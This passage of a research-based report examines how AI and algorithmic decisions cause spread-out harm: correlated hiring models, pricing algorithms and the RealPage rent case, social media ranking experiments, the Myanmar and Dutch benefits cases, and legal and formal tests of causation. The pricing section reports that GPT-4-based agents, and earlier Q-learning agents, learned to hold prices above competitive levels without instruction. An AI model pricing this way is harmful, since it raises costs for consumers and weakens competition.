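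The records also don't show whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. But pymetrics could run old models on new applicants, so the researchers could check whether every model rejected the same person. It scored 939 people with 495 models, and each person received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Applicants don't know which positions would accept them, however. An applicant who applied to the kinds of jobs that similar people applied for would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

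### Language models as recruiters

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when employers use general-purpose language models to read CVs, choosing models from different companies only partly restores the second opinion. They had 20 models from five companies rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, then simulated markets in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing interviewees at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

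Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would reject. However, the models tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction, and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, better models will make employers' decisions more alike.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested newer models from ten providers on a simulated task of choosing whom to interview. All of them rejected the same 17.3% of applicants, compared with 5.6% for base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The share rejected by every newer model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Earlier studies of discrimination had found that bias varied greatly between firms, so people who faced it at one firm could apply to a less biased one.

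Critics of this research object that applicants need one job, not an interview at every firm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* therefore focuses on who ends up employed. If 30 firms each fill one vacancy, 30 people get jobs whether or not the firms agree about whom to hire, so monoculture changes only which people get them.

Kim and colleagues tested this objection by simulating a market in which firms kept making offers until they filled their posts. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they preferred, because the favoured applicants had several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. But the applicants whom human raters considered best were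 less likely to find work when all firms shared one randomly chosen model than when firms used different models.

The objection is strong when firms must fill every post. It is weaker for loans, since a bank can lend less, and it barely addresses the harm to a person whom the same error keeps out of work for years.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers' decisions can also become alike because their software reacts to other sellers' software. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers whose pricing programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, p), of the long-run profit from charging price p after the sellers charged prices s in the previous round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another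 at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit this round + δ × best Q in the next situation]

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The programs could not communicate and nobody instructed them to cooperate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. In the main two-seller simulations, they earned most of the extra profit a monopoly would have made.

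To see why the high prices lasted, the researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, and both returned to roughly their original prices over the next several rounds. Undercutting brought a brief gain followed by a costly price war, the same punishment human cartels use to deter members from undercutting. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging simulated market to learn this, so the experiment shows that such pricing is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

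*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) looked for the effect among German petrol stations. Stations do not announce that they use pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. If several of these measures shifted at about the same time, they counted the station as an adopter. Many of the shifts came in 2017, when such software became widely available in Germany.

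Adoption raised profit margins by about 9% on average at stations with nearby competitors but not at stations without them. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. These comparisons help rule out the innocent explanation that the software just sets prices better, since a station without competitors should have gained from that too. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, so the researchers also used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters as a partial substitute for random assignment. The main weakness is that they never observed the software itself.

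Language models need far less practice to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked agents running on GPT-4, a model now several generations old, to set prices in a simulated market and earn as much as possible over the long run. Pairs of agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices rose, so a shop owner could raise prices across a market with a harmless-looking phrase.

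### RealPage and American rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords each day for their available apartments. The software drew on confidential rent and occupancy data from many landlords, including competitors. In the simulations, by contrast, each seller's program saw only prices. Renters began suing in 2022, alleging that landlords had used the software to coordinate rents and keep them above the competitive level. The US Department of Justice later brought its own case. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

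According to The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025), RealPage argued in its defence that its use of this data lowered rents and left fewer apartments empty. Its lawyer pointed out that the confidential data included the rents tenants actually paid, which are typically lower than advertised rents. Landlords were also free to ignore the recommendations. That freedom matters to whether they had an agreement, but it does not show that rents were unaffected, because recommendations can change the average rent even if many landlords sometimes reject them.

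Estimates of the effect vary. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, put it at about $25 a month per apartment. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, estimated an average of $70 a month for renters in buildings that used pricing algorithms. Both figures depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had competed. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords with the software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times. This partly supports RealPage's account, but software that responds better to demand can still weaken competition.

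A third set of figures comes from the renters' lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that the plan for dividing the settlement money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500, that is $30 to $195 a month. These percentages determine each renter's share and are not a court's finding about what the software did.

By late October 2026, no court had decided whether RealPage or the landlords broke the law. A judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. Under the terms announced in 2025, it may no longer use landlords' current confidential data to recommend rents, and any confidential data it uses to train its software must be at least a year old. On 15 October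 2026, another judge gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing. The renters' claims against RealPage itself continue, as Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports.

### Comparisons that can reveal the harm

If any single landlord among the forty had stopped using the software, rents across the city would hardly have changed, although they might have fallen if all forty had stopped. This is close to overdetermination, in which there are more contributions than the outcome needed, so removing any one changes nothing. An investigator who applied the but-for test to each landlord separately could clear all of them.

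Comparing landlords who use the software with neighbours who don't can also mislead. If the software pushes up rents in half the buildings in a district, tenants look for apartments in the other half, and rents rise there too. The gap between the two groups then understates the effect and could disappear. A better comparison is between markets where many landlords use the software and similar markets where few do. The petrol study did this on a small scale by comparing pairs of stations in which neither, one or both had adopted the software. Anyone who looked only at the pairs with one adopter would have concluded that the software had no effect on margins.

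In hiring, the useful comparison is between the same person's outcomes at different employers. A single employer cannot make it, because its records do not show what happened to the people it turned down. Improving its own model may not help those people much. Toups and colleagues found that when one of the commercial systems they studied became more accurate, only about 10% of its corrections were on items that both other systems got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected.

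A vendor holds records from many employers, but combining them can hide racial disparities in individual positions. Across all of pymetrics' positions, the models recommended every racial group at a rate of at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the usual US threshold for investigating discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues checked the positions separately, 10.6% of them fell significantly below that threshold for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. An investigator therefore needs records that identify both the position and the applicant. Pymetrics supplied such records voluntarily, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

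## When the harm passes through other people's choices

When a lending model gives a shop a low score, the lender refuses the loan almost automatically. Many distant harms happen only if somebody then freely chooses to do something harmful. For example, a social media company uses AI to rank posts, readers get angry, and one of a great many readers attacks a stranger. That reader is an intervening actor, a person or organisation whose own choice comes between the AI decision and the harm.

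Courts sometimes treat another person's free choice as breaking the chain of causation, but free choices can still have causes. Suppose 5 people in a large city would attack a refugee in a given year, and 8 would if a company ranked their feeds differently. All 8 would choose to attack, but the change in ranking would still have added 3 attackers, even if nobody could tell which 3. Researchers therefore look for changes in how often people make a choice. For social media, they have mostly studied each step separately: what ranking selects, how it changes readers and authors, and whether anyone acts differently offline.

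### What engagement ranking selects

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, the algorithm used by Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, such as whether the user would repost it, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined which tweets Twitter's algorithm selects. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 US users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random order. Because the second list depends on whom the user follows, comparing the two separates the effect of ranking from the effect of following angry accounts.

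The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet it picked would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets. Among political tweets the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The political tweets it picked were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and readers said they felt worse about those opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations.

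The researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown, which tests whether the algorithm is only giving them angry politics they want. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The researchers also built a third list from the tweets each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, largely because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The tweets' hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Ranking by what people say they want might therefore make feeds more pleasant without making them fairer to opponents.

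### How authors adapt

Ranking also affects what people write. Li and colleagues cite research that found that users who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. The research measured what people wrote, which may differ from how angry they felt.

If authors learn to write what the algorithm rewards, a chronological feed will contain those posts too. Readers also tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Both processes contaminate the chronological feed as a baseline, and Milli and colleagues note that the long-term effect on content could be larger than the one they measured. They also acknowledge that the changes in readers' feelings might not last, since they asked about each tweet immediately after the user read it.

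### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

The largest test of lasting effects took place around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

They spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, on polarization over issues, or on affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party.

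In a companion experiment, 23,000 Facebook users received feeds without reshared posts (Princeton SPIA, 2023). They saw far less political news, but again their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change. A third experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources and had a similar result. In all three, the estimated effect on affective polarization was below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error about as large.

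Whether that effect is small depends on whether it accumulates. Affective polarization in the US grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations that recurred every year and never faded would add up to as much in 37 years. The experiments cannot rule out such slow growth, but they provide no evidence for it. The history of polarization also counts against social media as the main cause. Polarization was rising for some 20 years before these platforms existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online.

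Critics also question the comparison. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* reports the objection that a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because the result depends on which posts are eligible to appear in it. A chronological feed of friends' original posts might have had very different effects from the one in the experiment. They further object that attitudes to political parties are stable and rarely respond to a short-term change in a product.

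Right after the election, Meta temporarily changed its default algorithm to show less news from untrustworthy sources, so users in the comparison group did not have the usual algorithm for part of the study.

### Changing the hostile posts themselves

A switch to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects could cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content. They recruited X users in the US who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political, and 1,256 of them completed the study in the summer of 2024.

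A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention began. For the next seven days, the extension pushed these posts far down some people's feeds and added more to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds.

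Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare these changes to about three years' rise in US polarization. The comparison helps in judging their size, but it doesn't show that one week reversed three years of polarization, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended and nobody knows how long the changes lasted. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group.

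The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the second saw only 23% more, yet their feelings changed by about the same amount. A few extra hostile posts may have as much effect as removing many, or the similarity may be chance. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions afterwards.

This experiment is good evidence that hostile posts make readers colder towards the other party, but it does not show how much X's own algorithm amplifies those posts. The researchers think ranking by engagement probably does amplify them, because political posts attract more engagement than other posts. But they also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which suggests that ranking by engagement would favour political posts in general, not hostile ones in particular.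 The 2023 audit did find that Twitter's algorithm favoured hostile tweets, but it examined an earlier version of the algorithm and relied on readers to judge which tweets were hostile.

In the experiment, removing hostile posts, as X could have done, did not significantly change how long people spent on the site or how often they reposted or liked posts, although a larger study might find a small drop.

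### Switching an algorithm on and switching it off

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had already used it for years, so their results are a poor guide to how those people would have turned out if they had never used it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

In the summer of 2023, researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without X's cooperation. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

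Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarization.

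The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% compared with 14.6%), more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already found, so they still saw those accounts' posts in the chronological feed.

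To check this, the researchers looked at what each person's chronological feed contained, or would have contained, at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people newly exposed to the algorithm than for people who had stayed off it. The algorithm's influence therefore lasted through choices the users had made themselves.

The explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers switched the algorithm on for people who had previously opted out of it, and these people may differ from other users in ways that no survey recorded. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference between switching on and switching off, but a trait such as a strong wish to control one's feed might account for it. The group was also a small part of the sample, since about 1,200 participants started on the chronological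 feed and the researchers switched the algorithm on for only about half of them.

The harm, if there is one, is that a company's ranking rule changed what people thought about a war and a criminal case without their knowledge. A shift to the right is not in itself a harm, and neither is a shift to the left. Influencing people without their knowledge comes close to Smuha's idea of societal harm, because citizens who never use X also have an interest in how voters form their opinions.

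### Why the experiments differ

The results conflict less than the headlines about them. Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues both found that switching an algorithm off did not change political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found that switching it on changed opinions about current events, which are easier to change than party loyalty. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings towards the other party, but they targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings. The platforms, years and algorithms also differed.

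The Meta studies were probably sensitive enough to detect an effect as large as the one on X. If people's ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would be 0.6 degrees, well below the changes of over 2 degrees on X. The changes that the Meta studies made therefore probably had a smaller effect, rather than a similar one that went undetected.

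All these experiments share a weakness called interference, which means that one person's feed can affect other people. If ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, people in both the treatment and control groups will read them, and comparing the groups will miss the effect. Experiments in which people leave a platform don't solve this, because their friends and representatives stay on it. Paying people to leave Facebook in 2018 reduced a broad index of political polarization, as Gauthier and colleagues note. But much of that reduction came from a question about how often people had seen news that explained the other party's point of view, and the measures of feeling towards the other party did not change significantly.

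### From posts to attacks

None of these experiments measured violence, which is too rare to appear in a study of a few thousand people. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, instead used natural experiments to study attacks on refugees in German towns during the refugee crisis of the mid-2010s. When anti-refugee posts became more common on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, attacks rose more in towns with heavier social media use than in otherwise similar towns.

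The link between Facebook use and attacks might arise because people in towns with heavy Facebook use react more strongly to bad news about refugees, whatever they read online. To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at periods when Facebook or the local internet connection failed. Outages have technical causes, so they should not depend on local attitudes toward refugees. During outages, the link disappeared. This is hard to explain by differences in temperament alone, because an outage does not change people's temperament.

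*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023) examines Twitter use and hate crimes against Muslims in the US. Twitter became popular at a festival in Texas in 2007, and the home counties of early users who attended still had unusually high Twitter use years later. After Donald Trump began his presidential campaign, anti-Muslim hate crimes increased more in counties with more Twitter users. The festival's influence on Twitter use helps rule out the possibility that prejudice had attracted people to Twitter, provided these counties were not already heading towards more hate crime for some other reason.

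These studies provide the best evidence that online hostility can lead to offline violence, but they do not isolate the effect of ranking. An outage removes the algorithm along with the hateful posts and the private messages in which people might plan an attack. The German study therefore supports the claim that Facebook contributed to attacks, but it does not show that Facebook with a chronological feed would have contributed less.

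### Myanmar

The same gap between a platform and its algorithm appears in the argument about Myanmar. In August 2017, the country's army began operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Soldiers killed thousands of people, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. By then, many people in Myanmar treated Facebook as the whole internet, and anti-Rohingya posts had circulated on it for years.

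The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar interviewed hundreds of victims and witnesses and collected hateful posts, including some by officials and prominent monks. In its 2018 report, the mission concluded that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had told reporters that March that social media had played a "determining role", but the report was more cautious. In it, the mission called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence, which suggests that it did not consider the question settled.

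Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. BSR interviewed affected people, campaigners and others in Myanmar, and published its findings in November 2018. It found that people had used Facebook to spread hatred and incite offline violence, and that the company had not done enough to prevent this. BSR studied the company's human rights duties and did not try to estimate how much violence would have happened without Facebook. Most of its recommendations concerned rules, enforcement and local engagement. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough before 2018.

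Amnesty International made the strongest claim about the AI system itself in *The Social Atrocity* (2022). It argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified anti-Rohingya content, and that Meta had thereby substantially contributed to the atrocities. Its evidence included interviews with Rohingya refugees and internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked. In one, from 2019, an employee wrote that recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished on the platform.

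That document is evidence of what Meta knew in 2019, but it concerns the platform worldwide and dates from two years after the expulsions. It cannot show which posts the algorithm promoted in Myanmar in 2017, how many soldiers or villagers saw them, or what those people would otherwise have done. Meta holds the ranking records that could show which posts were promoted. Amnesty's inference is reasonable given what audits elsewhere have found about engagement ranking, but nobody outside the company has been able to test it on data from Myanmar.

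When Amnesty published its report, Meta replied that it supported efforts to hold the army accountable. It pointed to the data it had voluntarily given to UN investigators and to its work with local groups, and did not address in detail whether its algorithms had contributed.

The but-for test gives different answers for different harms. The army had driven large numbers of Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, so it could probably have carried out the 2017 expulsions without the platform. A much more plausible claim is that Facebook increased the number of civilians who joined in or approved. Soldiers and officials also deliberately ran hateful accounts, so the unintended part of the harm is what Meta's design and neglect added to their campaign.

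### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, an algorithm contributed to harm through the choices of officials. Working parents there can claim a childcare benefit, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. Over roughly fifteen years up to 2019, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they should have.

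From 2013, the authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged an application. They then asked the parent for evidence, such as contracts and proof of payment. If something was missing, the authority could stop the benefit and demand repayment of everything it had paid.

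Suppose a mother received €15,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share of the childcare costs. Under the authority's "all or nothing" reading of the law, she owed the full €15,000. If officials also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, she could not get a repayment plan based on what she could afford. Many families fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes or jobs.

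Investigators blamed different links in this chain. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, for example by using whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator in the model. Amnesty also focused on the model, which it considered discriminatory by design because it treated people without Dutch nationality as more suspect.

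A parliamentary committee reached a much broader verdict in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), published in December 2020. It blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament, which had passed a law that made no allowance for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts, which had upheld a harsh reading of that law for years. The highest administrative court abandoned that reading only in October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

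The model's role was therefore real but limited. It affected whom officials investigated, so it could concentrate the damage on people without Dutch nationality. Law and practice determined how much an investigation could harm a family. Under a proportionate rule, the mother in the example would have owed about €200, and a false alarm would have meant an afternoon of paperwork.

Families were also ruined without the model. In one of the best-known cases, an anti-fraud team suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they used it. Other families received unjust demands before the model existed. Not using the model would have spared some parents and changed which others suffered, but it would not have prevented the scandal.

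Officials were supposed to be the safeguard, but they could not easily correct a score that nobody had explained to them. A review that checked only for complete paperwork would confirm many suspicions, because busy parents' paperwork is often incomplete. As with the doctors at the US hospital who saw patients' risk scores, having a person make the final decision did not ensure that anyone corrected the model.

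The last step, from debt to wider family ruin, is hard to measure even in a case this thoroughly investigated. Child protection services removed more than a thousand children of affected parents from their homes. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared families affected by the scandal with similar families outside it, and did not find that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely on average. That result does not rule out an effect in particular families, and it does not concern the debts, which came directly from the authority's demands.

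### Unfair machines and unpunished people

An AI decision can also change how its recipient later treats strangers. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on this, with 2,425 participants. Each participant first received an unfair share of money or tasks from either an AI or a human, chosen at random. Participants then learned that a different person had treated somebody else unfairly, and could give up some of their own reward to punish the person responsible.

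People were less willing to pay for the punishment if an AI had treated them unfairly:

| Experiment | Participants | Punished after unfair AI | Punished after unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The rates were much lower in the first experiment, possibly because in the later ones the costly option also rewarded a third player who had behaved fairly. In experiment 3, the first stage involved time instead of money, and the second-stage choices had real consequences. The gap between AI and human was about as large as before, so it does not seem to depend on the two situations being alike.

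Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to participants blaming the AI less than the human for the same unfair allocation, which reduced their desire to punish injustice. In The Next Web's *Unfair decisions by AI could make us indifferent to bad behaviour* (2024), three of the researchers connect this to people who report wrongdoing at work or boycott companies they consider harmful. If the effect carries over to such cases, it could harm people who never dealt with the AI system, such as a worker whose colleague stays silent about a bullying manager.

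The experiments compare people treated unfairly by an AI with people treated unfairly by a human. The first group may have punished the next cheat less because the AI made them care less, as the name "AI-induced indifference" suggests, or because being cheated by a person made the second group keener than usual to punish. Telling these explanations apart requires a third group whom nobody has treated unfairly. If the second explanation is right, replacing unfair officials with equally unfair software would still reduce punishment, but adding unfair software where there had been no unfairness would not. The experiments also involved a single decision in a game, so they are weak evidence about how someone would behave after a real system had refused them a loan or a benefit.

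## When a single decision counts as a cause

People who agree on every fact about a harm can still disagree about what caused it. In a simplified version of the high street case, a bank's model refuses loans to all ten shops. Each shop closes without a loan but would have stayed open with one. The street fails if six or more shops close, so it fails. Nothing in this case is uncertain, but the main tests of causation give different answers about whether a single refusal, such as the bakery's, was a cause of the street's failure.

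By the but-for test, the refusal to lend to the bakery did not cause the street's failure. If the bank had made that loan, nine shops would still have closed, and six closures were enough for the street to fail. The same reasoning rules out each of the other nine refusals, even though the ten refusals together were the only cause of the failure. This problem, called overdetermination, also arises with the forty landlords who used RealPage's software.

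### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

One response is the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended this idea, and the legal scholar Richard Wright gave it its current name. The bakery's refusal and any five others are together enough to make the street fail, but those five alone are not. The bakery's refusal is therefore a cause, and so is each of the other nine.

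The order of events can change this result. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) turns the NESS test into a program that automated agents could use to reason about their actions. In its example, two such agents each run a factory, one making speakers and the other medicines, and both factories discharge waste into the same lake. Either discharge alone would leave a village without drinking water. If the factories start production together, both are causes. If the speaker factory starts a few hours before the medicine factory, the village has already lost its water when the second discharge arrives, so the speaker factory is the cause.

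The high street works the same way. If the shops close one at a time, the street fails at the sixth closure, so the refusals behind the last four closures did not contribute to its failure. An investigator therefore needs to know when each shop closed as well as how many did.

Critics object that the NESS test depends on reliable generalisations about which conditions are enough to produce which outcomes. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law, they argue that such generalisations are almost entirely confined to inorganic physical processes and do not cover human decisions. For example, a shopkeeper who is turned down by a bank might borrow from her sister. Defenders reply that the but-for test has the same problem, since working out what would have happened without the refusal also requires generalising about shops. That reply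 is convincing, but both tests still depend on knowledge that investigators often lack.

For harmful actions, courts in English-speaking countries mostly reach the same answer as the NESS test. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that they impose liability when, for example, any two of three people's actions would have been enough for the harm, so no single action was necessary. But if several people each fail to prevent a harm, and any one failure would have been enough for it to happen, courts mostly hold none of them liable, even if each had a duty to act. The older entry, by contrast, describes it as intuitively clear that two contractors who both fail to deliver essential supplies are each responsible for the delay.

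Refusing a loan looks more like an omission than an action, whereas recalling existing loans or raising rents is an action. The law could therefore treat two AI systems differently even if they did equal damage to a street, because one refused new loans and the other recalled existing ones.

### Changing the other decisions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different approach in 2001. They kept the but-for test but allowed it to be applied in circumstances that differ from the actual ones. Their method describes a case with variables and equations. For the high street, let Rᵢ be 1 if the bank refuses shop i and 0 if it lends. F, which is 1 if the street fails and 0 if it survives, is then

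F = 1 if R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀ ≥ 6, and F = 0 otherwise

In the original definition, an event can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other variables. If the bank had lent to four of the other shops, six refusals would remain, including the bakery's, and the street would fail with the bakery's refusal and survive without it. The bakery's refusal is therefore a cause under this definition, as it is under the NESS test. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that a version of the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet.

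A further condition in the definition excludes backups that never took effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, her throw is a cause and Billy's is not, as long as the model has variables for whose rock hit the bottle.

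The original definition still counted too many things as causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a prisoner who is shot dead by one man while another holds a loaded gun but never fires. The original definition makes whoever loaded the unused gun a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on the loading if the second man had fired and the first had not. Halpern and Pearl fixed this in 2005, but similar oddities remained. When a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, the two votes for the loser are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if a third candidate stands and gets no votes, because they would have mattered under some imaginary distribution of the other votes.

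Halpern's modified definition rules out such imaginary changes. It has three conditions:

- The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- Changing the supposed cause would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the supposed cause meets the first two conditions.

On the high street, the bank actually refused the other nine shops, so holding those decisions fixed does not make the bakery's refusal decisive. The street survives only if at most five shops close, so the bank would have had to reverse five refusals to save it. Any five refusals together are therefore a cause, and the bakery's refusal belongs to 126 of the 252 possible groups of five. Halpern would call it "part of a cause", which he thinks is often what people mean by "a cause" in everyday speech.

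An advantage of this definition is that it separates necessary contributions from unnecessary ones. If the street failed only when all ten shops closed, each refusal would be a cause by itself. The definition can also reflect the order of events. Suppose the model includes the fact that the last four shops closed too late to matter. If that fact is held fixed, a loan to any one of the first six would have saved the street, so each of those six refusals is a cause by itself and the last four are not part of any cause.

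### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions make causation a matter of yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead propose a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each vote has a degree of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each vote has a degree of 1/6. In the high street example, k is 4 and each refusal has a degree of 1/5. An event that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

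This measure fits how people judge members of a group. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on a game in which players counted triangles. The measure predicted people's judgements of responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer. This supports the measure as an account of how people assign responsibility, but their judgements could be mistaken.

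The ten refusals' degrees of responsibility add up to 2, so they are not shares of the harm, and a court could not use them to divide damages. Perversely, each refusal's degree also falls as the bank refuses more shops. If the bank had refused exactly six shops, each refusal would have had a degree of 1. With ten refusals, each has a degree of 1/5. If the bank had refused all 100 shops on a longer street that would also fail after six closures, each refusal would have had a degree of 1/95. Someone who reviewed the refusals one at a time would therefore find each less important as the bank did more damage.

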